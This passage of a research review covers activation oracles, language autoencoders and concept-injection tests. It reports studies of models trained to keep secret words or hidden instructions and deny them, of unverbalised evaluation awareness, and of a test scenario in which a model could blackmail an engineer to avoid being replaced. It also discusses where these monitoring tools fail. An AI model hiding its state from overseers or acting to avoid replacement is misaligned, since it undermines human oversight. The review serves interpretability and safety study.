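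The second experiment by Jakkli and colleagues shows how this can happen. They took cases where the oracle had correctly said why a reasoning model was about to change course. They then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason, without changing the tokens whose activations the oracle would read. In one case the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. It originally used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and in the edited version it checked only the last digit. Both times, the oracle got activations from only a full stop and "Wait,". It described the model as exploring algebraic identities before the edit, and as unsure about the result "beyond the last digit" after it.

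Over 15 edited cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, kept its old answer in five, and changed to a wrong answer in two. In all eight correct updates, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading, as with the units digit here. The activations clearly affected its answers, because nothing else in its input had changed, but anyone could have read the keyword in the transcript.

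Some problems require the oracle to report something that isn't in the text. Jakkli and colleagues gave the model arithmetic problems to answer without written reasoning, and asked the oracle what number the model would give. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. They point out that the correct number could still have ranked high among the oracle's candidate answers, which they didn't check.

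### When the oracle does as well with nothing to read

The no-activation baseline produced an even odder result in a test of censorship. Qwen models know facts about politically sensitive events in China that they deny or refuse to discuss. Jakkli and colleagues hoped an oracle could reveal what a Qwen model was withholding as it wrote a censored answer. They asked about three topics and ran three checks on each to see whether the oracle detected the censorship.

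| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghur detention | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The oracle detected censorship in five of nine checks with activations and in seven of nine without them. Nine checks are far too few to show that activations made the oracle worse, but there is no sign that they helped.

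The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so its weights already encode the censored facts. A question such as whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting also indicates which facts are relevant. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training on many questions about hidden instructions had partly removed the oracle's tendency to avoid discussing the censored facts. Someone who ran only the experiment in the first column could easily have mistaken facts from the oracle's weights for information the target was hiding.

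The equivalent mistake for sentiment would be to ask "Is the model hiding its dislike of this terrible film?" and treat a yes as information read from the activations.

### More activations against the full text

Bauer and colleagues replied in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many earlier tests had given the oracle too few activations. They asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and asked an ordinary Qwen3-8B with the full text the same question. The oracle did worse than the ordinary model when given only the last activation, equally well with about 20, and better with 50.

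Text inversion alone can't easily explain this result, because the text reader had all the words and the oracle could at best recover some of them. However, the oracle had been trained to answer questions about activations, while the text reader had no special training. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same questions but given the text instead of the activations.

The researchers tried something like that early in the project, giving a model all the context up to the relevant point and training it on the same objective. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. The result would make sense, because a copy of the target that reads the same text computes much the same activations and can use them to answer. If the result were the same across tasks, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring a model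 whose text we can see. They could still show which activation contains a piece of information, or help to audit a model that has changed through fine-tuning.

### Traits a model can't name from the text

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence that descriptions can tell us more than the text does. They looked for facts that help a model predict the next word but that it has probably never learned to state. They chose three: a blogger's age group, the period a book dates from, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed texts that revealed the answer, which left 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays.

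They then asked Qwen3-8B to identify each trait, using 32 phrasings of the question. They gave Qwen either the text itself or only NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost every phrasing.

This is roughly the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, and it fits their definition of privileged information fairly well. The information was in Qwen's activations, and asking Qwen about the text in 32 different ways did not bring it out as reliably. If the verbaliser had only recovered the words of the text, Qwen should have done worse with the description than with the original.

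But the information was in the text too. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the text than Qwen was from the descriptions. So the descriptions revealed something Qwen couldn't readily say, though a good reader could find it in the text. Bazzani and Mossing accept that these tests won't work on a model as capable as Opus, and recommend first checking that the model can't report the trait.

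Some of Qwen's improvement may also come from Claude. In its warm start, the NLA learned to imitate descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had read the texts. If Sonnet tended to mention when a passage sounded Victorian, the NLA would have learned to do the same from Qwen's activations. The activations would still have to contain the clues, but the NLA could have learned from Sonnet to infer a date from them. One could test this by training Qwen to write Sonnet's descriptions from the text and checking whether they help as much as the NLA's.

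Descriptions can add little when a review is plainly positive or negative, because Qwen can already classify it. They might add more for a subtler quality, such as irritation behind polite wording.

### Does the model suspect a test?

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently without writing that it has noticed, so even a very good reader may not be able to tell from the text. Safety researchers call this unverbalised evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Claude Opus 4.6 by taking NLA descriptions at 50 random points in each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The model's judgements matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they marked by hand.

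The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, the model's output never mentioned being tested. In one scenario, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, a description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

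Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed as expected. The measurement was higher on evaluations than on real use. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question into a message from a chemist with a puzzling lab result. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being evaluated and fell when they steered it away.

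We would expect these shifts if the descriptions track the model's suspicions, but most of them would also appear if the descriptions tracked the text. A verbaliser that recovers "(A) Trans-propenyl acetate (B) Cis-propenyl acetate" may write that the text comes from a benchmark, whether or not the target has inferred this. Rewriting the prompt removes those words as well as any suspicion they caused. Steering is better evidence because the prompt stays the same, but adding a direction for "evaluation" could make a description mention evaluations even if unsteered descriptions are inaccurate.

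The percentages are also hard to interpret. If one description in 50 is enough to flag a response, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of responses. The method can also undercount awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 random points often missed the place where the model expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the numbers only to compare evaluations or conditions.

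*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to supply the missing ground truth. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without saying in its reasoning that it had recognised one. The presence or absence of the sign labels each response. They tried to predict this label from earlier activations, using readers built on the original model, which hadn't been trained to use the sign.

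The best readout from an activation oracle had a median AUC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts. The best linear probe reached 0.661, and the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it tends to make more likely, reached 0.717. None was reliable on all four sets. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of many readouts after seeing the results. On one set, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, well above all three readouts. The study didn't include NLAs, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier findings, but it suggests that this state is hard to read even when the model has learned to signal it.

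### Predicting what would change the answer

Auditors often want to know why a model did something, which the text doesn't state. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation readers help with such questions. Their system runs a model on real user conversations, picks out unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function called with the values 10 and 2 as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

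Each experiment of this kind gives a claim known to be true or false, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs". Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, none of these tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The AUC fell by 0.012 with the NLA and by 0.005 with each of the other two, differences small enough to be due to chance. Results were similar with a second target model, with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions, and with more calls.

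Opus did use the tools' output. In the Gemma example, Opus read in an NLA description that the model was probably generating a random integer between min and max, and this helped Opus see that the names were misleading. Elsewhere, the descriptions misled Opus about as often as they helped.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which Opus could already see in the transcript, but they almost never included the connection between the two. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances. The connection might instead be in the model's weights, or it might be in the activations, but current tools can't express it.

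The same thing could easily happen with sentiment. Suppose a model gives an unusually apologetic reply to a customer's review, and a verbaliser correctly reports the review's negative tone and the reply's apologetic tone. Those reports wouldn't show that the negative tone caused the apology, because the model might apologise just as much to a happy customer. The simplest way to find out is to rewrite the review to be positive and run the model again.

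These results don't rule out a benefit on harder cases. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories, and anyone who can run the model can test claims about them directly. Auditors turn to activation readers mainly when they can't design a clean experiment, as with a model that may be trying to deceive a grader. The researchers treat their test as a stand-in for those cases and consider failure on easier ones discouraging.

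They also tested whether activation readers are at least useful for suggesting explanations. Four case studies from the original NLA work had traced odd behaviour to a cause, such as faulty training data that made Claude answer English prompts in Russian. The researchers described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which had finished training before that work came out, and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This may somewhat overstate how easy the causes were to guess, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. Karvonen and colleagues note in a blog post on the study that most of the case studies in AI companies' published safety reports include no comparison with a reader of the transcript, so we generally can't tell how much the activations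 added.

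## Can descriptions reveal steering or trained-in concepts that the text does not show?

Steering mostly avoids the problem of text inversion, because the experimenter adds a known concept that the text doesn't contain. If the text is about tax law and the added concept is the sea, a verbaliser that describes the sea can't have got it from the text. A fair test needs either a fixed text or a check that the model's output doesn't show the concept yet.

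### Steering too weak to show in the output

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports mostly negative results, but one small test of steering went well. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for pirates to a model while it answered a question about its day. They raised the coefficient from 0 to 1 and asked the oracle five questions at each setting, such as "Is the model behaving strangely?"

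At a steering strength of 0.15, the model's answer was nearly identical to its unsteered one, and a language model that read only the answer found no changes. But the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". By 0.5, the model was writing "Ahoy, matey!", so the steering was obvious from the text. At 1.0, the model produced only a string of 4s, and the oracle's answers were empty.

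This result covers one concept, and the post doesn't give the number of repeats or the oracle's answers at a coefficient of 0. Those answers matter because the oracle sometimes mentions water for no reason. In another example from the post, the model is working out how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the oracle describes it as uncertain about "the exact number of fish in the pond".

The text reader was also bound to fail at 0.15, because the text had barely changed. A linear probe along the pirate direction would presumably have detected the vector too, but only someone who already suspected a pirate concept would have built that probe. The oracle needed only general questions.

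### Injecting 58 concepts

Bazzani and Mossing ran a much larger test on their NLAs for Qwen3-8B. They adapted 58 concepts from Lindsey's experiments and computed a steering vector for each from 64 pairs of passages written by Claude Opus 4.8. (They left out xylophones, because that vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones.) They then ran Qwen on 48 educational web pages and changed the activation at every token of layer 12:

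h' = h + αmv

Here v is the steering vector scaled to length 1, m is the median length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. The NLA described the resulting activations, and Claude Sonnet judged whether each description was noticeably about the concept.

Most of the reported scores use α = 1, which makes the added vector as long as a typical activation. If the two are at right angles, the concept accounts for half of the new activation's squared length. At α = 0.25 it would account for only about 6%, so weaker steering should be harder to describe. Yet Khan and colleagues shifted a small Qwen model's preference for "positive" over "negative" by adding a vector only 5% as long as the activation. An NLA that passes at α = 1 could therefore miss steering strong enough to affect what a model does.

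The baseline NLA was trained only on layer 24, but it named the injected concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. One likely reason is that every layer adds its own output to the residual stream, so the injected vector makes up a smaller share of the activation by layer 24. Later layers may also have turned the concept into something else, such as a preference for certain next words.

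The multilayer NLA, which receives layers 8 to 35, was more sensitive to the injected concepts. Bazzani and Mossing point out that this isn't surprising, because its input includes the layer where they added the vector. Reading many layers is still useful, since an auditor looking for an unknown concept won't know which layer to read.

The same reasoning may explain why the factuality reward made the NLA less sensitive to steering. An injected concept is meant not to fit the text, so the NLA may have learned to play down anything unexpected. If so, training a verbaliser to be accurate about ordinary text can make it worse at reporting what the text doesn't show.

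### Secrets that training put there

An auditor is more likely to face a concept that training put into a model than one that somebody is injecting as it runs. To imitate this, researchers fine-tune a model to have a known secret or quirk, and call the result a model organism. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on three kinds, which Cywiński and colleagues had designed:

- Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B play a guessing game called Taboo. Each gives hints about its own secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it.
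- Other versions of Gemma answer as though the user were a man, or as though the user were a woman, and deny knowing the user's gender.
- A version of Llama-3.3-70B follows hidden instructions that arrive in base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and keeps them to itself.

The researchers demanded the secret from each model with a prompt such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The models don't reveal their secrets in reply. The oracle then received the prompt's activations and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

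It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It recovered the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It identified the user's gender 97% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time.

The earlier methods were not strong baselines. The best method that did not use the model's internals was to write the start of a user message, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat this method on only two of the three tasks.

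The choice of tokens also made a large difference. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions named 4.4% of the secret words from the activations of the whole prompt, but 21.6% from those of a single token, the one that opens the model's turn. Researchers who know the secret word can try several tokens and keep the best, but an auditor who doesn't know it can't tell which token is best.

Karvonen and colleagues say that nobody could recover any of these secrets from the prompt alone. This seems doubtful for the hidden instructions, because base64 is a standard encoding that anyone can decode. The secret words and the users' genders are better tests, since they exist only in the models' weights.

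A model's hints about a secret word can reveal the word in the text. To rule this out, Torrielli and colleagues applied Anthropic's released NLAs for four models, without further training, to versions of those models that hid "moon", "ship" or "snow". The three versions of each model received the same prompts, none of which contained any of the three words. The descriptions contained the version's own word at 12% to 25% of tokens in these prompts, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the text was the same for all three versions.

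These rates are still low for someone who doesn't know the secret and has to pick it out from the wrong answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes one remedy, which is to accept a word only if ten sampled answers agree on it, though this produces an answer less often.

### Reading the difference between two models

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can subtract most of what the text contributes. They run both models on the same text and compute, at each token,

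δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracles the differences that fine-tuning made to a model's activations, a type of input the oracles had never trained on. They had fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They prompted the models for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and asked the oracle only "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent based on GPT-5 then used ten of the oracle's answers to work out what the fine-tuning had been about.

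The agent averaged about 2 out of 5. A score of 2 means the agent named the subject, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. It did equally well with an existing method, the Activation Difference Lens, and slightly worse when it could only chat with the models. Higher scores may not have been possible for most of the models, because only one of the six often misbehaved outside its subject.

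NLAs can also describe differences between activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues first checked whether adding and subtracting activations gives sensible descriptions. They used analogies such as king − man + woman, where the right answer is "queen". When they took the activations at the words themselves, the descriptions named the right answer 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

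The researchers then tried the NLAs on activation differences from secret-word models, using prompts unrelated to the game. This recovered the word for most of the models. The word appeared most often at tokens before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks. The secret was therefore present before the model had processed anything relevant to it.

They also repeated the bad-advice audit on three models. The average grades out of 5 were 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens, 3.18 for an activation oracle, 2.67 for the NLA and 1.80 for an agent that could only chat. The NLA's descriptions usually began with a genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent tended to mistake the genre for the main finding.

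The researchers trained the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B further on differences, rewarding it for naming the secret words of six models. On seven models with other secret words, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The same approach raised the share for Gemma-3-12B only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

### Why trained-in secrets may be unusually easy to read

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these successes are less impressive because fine-tuning changes activations in a similar way even on unrelated texts. For each of 33 fine-tuned models, the researchers averaged δ over 10,000 unrelated texts at each of the first five tokens. Changes that differed from text to text would mostly have cancelled out, but the average clearly reflected the training subject. When the researchers used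 it as a steering vector, the models wrote text much like their training data, whatever the prompt was about.

An agent with access to these results identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Narrow fine-tuning therefore acts much like a steering vector that is always on. All the training examples share one subject, so a model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by taking the average difference between the two models' activations and replacing the fine-tuned model's component along that direction with the original model's. Three models all became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect from overfitting.

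The trace is weaker when the training data are more varied. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

This objection is weaker against the secret-word results of Karvonen and colleagues, because 90% of the fine-tuning data for those models was general chat. But Blasi Núñez and colleagues could read the secret before the user's message, which suggests that similar models do carry a constant trace.

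Whether a description reveals a trained-in concept can depend as much on how researchers trained the concept in as on the verbaliser. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. They then gave activation oracles the models' activations from unrelated prompts.

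The oracles' success still varied widely with the method used to give the model its quirk. They often did worse when researchers had built the quirk into one stage of the model's original training than when they had added it afterwards. They generally did much worse when the model had learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of another model that had it. Most traits that worry auditors arise during broad training, so the harder cases are probably more realistic.

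A constant trace doesn't help an auditor learn about a state that changes from prompt to prompt. This may partly explain why oracles did poorly in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, where the model was supposed to signal a test only when it recognised one.

### A loud signal and a quiet one

A small calculation shows how different these cases are. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is always 10 and stands for everything except gloom. The second measures how far the activation extends along a "gloom" direction, and in neutral text it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

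First, an experimenter adds a gloom vector of length 10, which corresponds roughly to α = 1. A typical activation changes from (10, 0) to (10, 10), so gloom makes up half of its squared length. Almost no neutral activations have a second number close to 10, so the AUC for telling steered activations from neutral ones is nearly 1.

Suppose instead that nobody steers the model, and it reads a polite complaint that raises the second number by only 0.5. A typical activation is then (10, 0.5), and gloom makes up about 0.25% of its squared length. The shift is smaller than the ordinary variation between neutral texts. If that variation follows a bell curve, even measuring the second number perfectly gives an AUC of only 0.64.

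Finally, suppose fine-tuning adds the same 0.5 to every activation. On a single text, this shift is as hard to detect as the complaint. But the researcher can average over 100 texts, which shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 while the shift stays at 0.5. The AUC for distinguishing the two models' averages is then above 0.999. Subtracting the original model's activations on the same texts makes the shift even clearer. Neither method works for the complaint, because its gloom is in only one text.

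A verbaliser that detects the first or third kind of gloom may therefore miss the second. Some natural sentiment is stronger. A plainly hostile review moves the activation a long way, which is why linear probes do so well on reviews, but its tone is also obvious from the words. A description would tell us most when the sentiment is subtle, and success on steered activations is weak evidence that a verbaliser can detect subtle sentiment.

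### Oracles that learn to ignore a concept

A verbaliser can also fail on a strong signal. An oracle's answer can change without a matching change in the target's behaviour, although *Dreaming Vectors*, a forum post, found only one reliable example.

A more thoroughly studied failure comes from training the oracle on activations from the fine-tuned model it will audit, though this seems like a sensible improvement. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They trained a separate oracle on each version's activations, using the standard oracle tasks. The table shows how often the oracles named the hidden word when the target model had trained only on the guessing game and would give hints.

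| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

(These scores are not comparable with the 21% above. The base model is different, and here the activations came from the target's replies, some of which contained hints.)

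The oracle that should have been best suited to the task did worst. Its failure was also specific to the word. Bersia and Gaintseva trained another model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle from the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle from the "moon" model did the reverse.

The oracle still represented the word internally, since a linear probe on its late activations could identify the word far more often than chance. Switching off the oracle's fine-tuned weights in layers 18 to 23 restored more of the right word's probability than switching them off in other layers. So the oracle had learned not to give the word as an answer, even though it still represented it.

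This may happen because the hidden word leaves a trace in nearly all of the oracle's training activations but has nothing to do with the correct answers. Ignoring the trace then doesn't make the oracle's answers worse and may improve them. The NLA that dropped its sentence about Carthage had learned to leave out something constant for a similar reason. This account would also explain why further training on secret-word models helped the NLA of Blasi Núñez and colleagues, since they rewarded it directly for naming the word.

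The study used only one base model and five words. The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse instead of giving hints, and every oracle did worse on those models. Until someone tests this more widely, it seems safer to audit a fine-tuned model with an oracle trained on the original model. An oracle trained on the activations of a model that is always cheerful might learn to stop mentioning cheerfulness.

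## Can a model notice and name a concept injected while it answers?

In concept injection, a researcher adds a known concept's steering vector while a model is running and asks the model whether it notices anything, rather than giving activations to a verbaliser. The researcher knows the correct answer because they chose what to add.

Lindsey introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and ran it on nine Claude models. It works as follows:

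1. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey sends the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activation at the last token before the reply. He then subtracts the average activation for the same request about other words.
2. A first message tells the model that the researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. After a reply of "Ok", a second message asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
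3. On injection trials, Lindsey multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it at one layer. He starts just before the second message and continues at every token until the model finishes its answer.
4. On control trials, he adds nothing.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept.

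Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials, which used 50 randomly chosen words. That rate is the best result from a search over layers and injection strengths, so it may be slightly too high. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4.1 did better with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" than with other kinds of word. None of the nine models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, though the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

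Most trials failed. The model usually noticed nothing when the injection was weak, and it rambled about the concept or wrote nonsense when the injection was very strong. At strengths in between, it sometimes denied an injection that was plainly affecting it. With the vector for "ocean", it wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### Why the model has to say "yes" first

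Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria, three of which came up earlier. The description must be correct (accuracy), it must depend causally on the state (grounding), and the state must influence it inside the model, not through text the model has already written (internality). If a model calls itself a transformer because it learned to in training, the description is accurate but not grounded. The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation. Before or while it describes the state, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, not simply turn the state into a word.

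This last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher adds the vector for "love" to a model's activations and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as it would without the vector, and then write "love" because the vector makes that word more likely. The answer would be accurate and grounded even if the model had detected nothing about its own state before writing the word.

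This explanation is harder to defend when the model is asked a yes-or-no question. The vector for "love" makes "love" and related words more likely, but it has no obvious connection with "yes". To answer "yes" on injection trials and "no" on control trials, the model needs a further step that turns an unusual activation into an answer about it.

The order of the answer also matters for internality. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought. Such answers don't count as successes because the model could have inferred the injection from reading its own sentence.

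Naming the concept is weaker evidence of introspection than the "yes" before it. Once a model has written that the injected thought is about something, a noun has to follow, and the vector is still making "amphitheaters" more likely. Lindsey accepts that even the "yes" is only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, and that the rest of an answer may be confabulation. For example, Opus 4.1 adds that a thought feels "artificially placed", which the experiment can't confirm.

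In another experiment, Lindsey doesn't tell the model about injection. He asks it what word comes to mind when it reads a sentence, but fills in the reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asks whether the model meant to say that, it usually says the word was an accident. If he adds the "bread" vector to the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 is more likely to say that it meant the word, and it makes up a reason. Adding the vector after the reply doesn't have a similar effect, so the model seems to base its answer on what it was representing before the word appeared. The effect is strongest at a layer just past the middle of the model, which suggests that it depends on a different mechanism from the detection of injected thoughts.

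### A signal that Qwen doesn't report

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter version of the test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. The researchers added the vector only while the model processed the first message and its fixed reply, and removed it before asking the question. The model could therefore detect the injection only through attention, which can copy information forward from the altered positions. They also started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

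With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a passage to the first message that explained how a transformer could access its own earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. This raised the probability of "yes" to 0.8% without an injection (a false positive) and 39.9% with one. Filler text of the same length, tested with the same question, had only a minor effect.

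Results with other prompts don't fit the explanation that the model needed to learn that introspection was possible. The passage worked at least as well when the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights. The best prompt was a passage of meaningless filler followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, which gave an average accuracy of 84% across injection and control trials. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative passage lowered this average from 75.2% to 37.9%. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect injections.

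The model's layers also contain more evidence of the injection than its output shows. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. On injection trials, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the model to deny having such abilities, but they didn't test this.

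They also tested whether the model could identify the concept. They injected one of nine concepts and asked the model for that concept's number in a shuffled list. Because the answer was a digit, a vector that made the word "love" more likely would not directly favour the right answer.

They report the result as mutual information, which measures how much the answer reduces our uncertainty about the injected concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would score log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits and guessing would score 0. The informative passage raised the score from 0.61 bits to 1.05, which is about a third of the maximum. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 1.05 bits is like narrowing nine concepts down to about 4.3.

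That average can hide large differences between concepts. A model that always recognised two of the nine and couldn't tell the other seven apart would score 3.17 − (7/9) × log₂ 7 = 0.99 bits, nearly the same. The actual results were very uneven. With the highest-scoring prompt, at 1.66 bits, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". With the same prompt, it detected injections no better than chance. A model's activations can evidently contain information about which concept was injected even when its answers don't show whether there was an injection.

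### Training a model to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to notice and name injected concepts. They used vectors for 500 concepts, adding each vector at the last token of a prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In another quarter, it had to name the injected concept even though the prompt suggested a different one. The remaining examples contained random noise or no injection.

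The researchers then tested the models on 121 concepts that weren't in the training data. The best detector, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. It had no false positives. Results varied a lot between models, and Llama-3-8B detected only 43.3% after training.

Rivera and Africa explain why this should be learnable by treating detection as an affine readout, which is a weighted sum of an activation's entries plus a constant. A linear probe computes the same kind of score. Suppose the activations for a prompt x normally vary around an average μ(x), following a bell curve with covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Steering changes the activation from h to h + αv. For a known vector v, the best detector computes

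s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ(x))

and reports an injection if s is above a threshold. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The ratio of signal to noise is

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Adding α times (2, 0) gives a ratio of 2α, while adding α times (0, 2) gives only 0.5α. The two vectors have the same length, but the first is four times easier to detect because activations normally vary less in that direction. To name the concept, a model could compute one such score for each concept and choose the highest. Fine-tuning can teach this easily because layers already compute weighted sums. The account also predicts a sharp threshold, and Gemma-2-9B showed one, detecting almost no injections at strengths below 1 and over 90% at a strength of 2.

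The models detect new concepts, which a separate score for each training concept wouldn't explain, so the researchers followed the injected vectors through the later layers of Gemma-2-9B. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity with a shared direction of about 0.2 at layer 28, where they added the vectors, and about 0.75 at layer 41. They fitted an affine map, Av + b, to predict the change at layer 41 from the vector v. On new concepts, its predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual changes.

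They then added the predicted change at layer 41, skipping the layers in between. The model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after an ordinary injection at layer 28. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326. So the later layers turn many different vectors into a similar signal that a single readout can detect.

This ability is narrower than the term "steering awareness" might suggest. The trained Gemma also detected vectors that the researchers had computed by other methods, but mainly those that pointed in similar directions to the training vectors. It detected at least 64% of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more, and under 10% of those below 0.3. Detection also didn't help the models resist steering. Vectors that pushed Gemma towards a wrong answer succeeded 14.1% of the time before training and 39.6% after, partly because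 the original model more often produced nonsense under strong steering. If an affine readout can do the task, good performance doesn't show that a model represents its own state in the sense of Lindsey's fourth criterion.

### Does steering simply make "yes" more likely?

A different worry with the untrained models is that injection might make them more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the probability of "yes" on obvious factual questions changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

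A forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, argues that such controls are too weak because they count answers or measure probabilities. For example, suppose that injection adds 4 to the log-odds of "yes", which is the log of the ratio of its probability to that of "no". If a model is asked whether the Earth is flat and its log-odds are −10, the probability of "yes" rises only from 0.005% to 0.25%. If its log-odds are −2 when it is asked about injected thoughts, the probability rises from 12% to 88%, which looks like detection even though injection shifted the log-odds equally in both cases.

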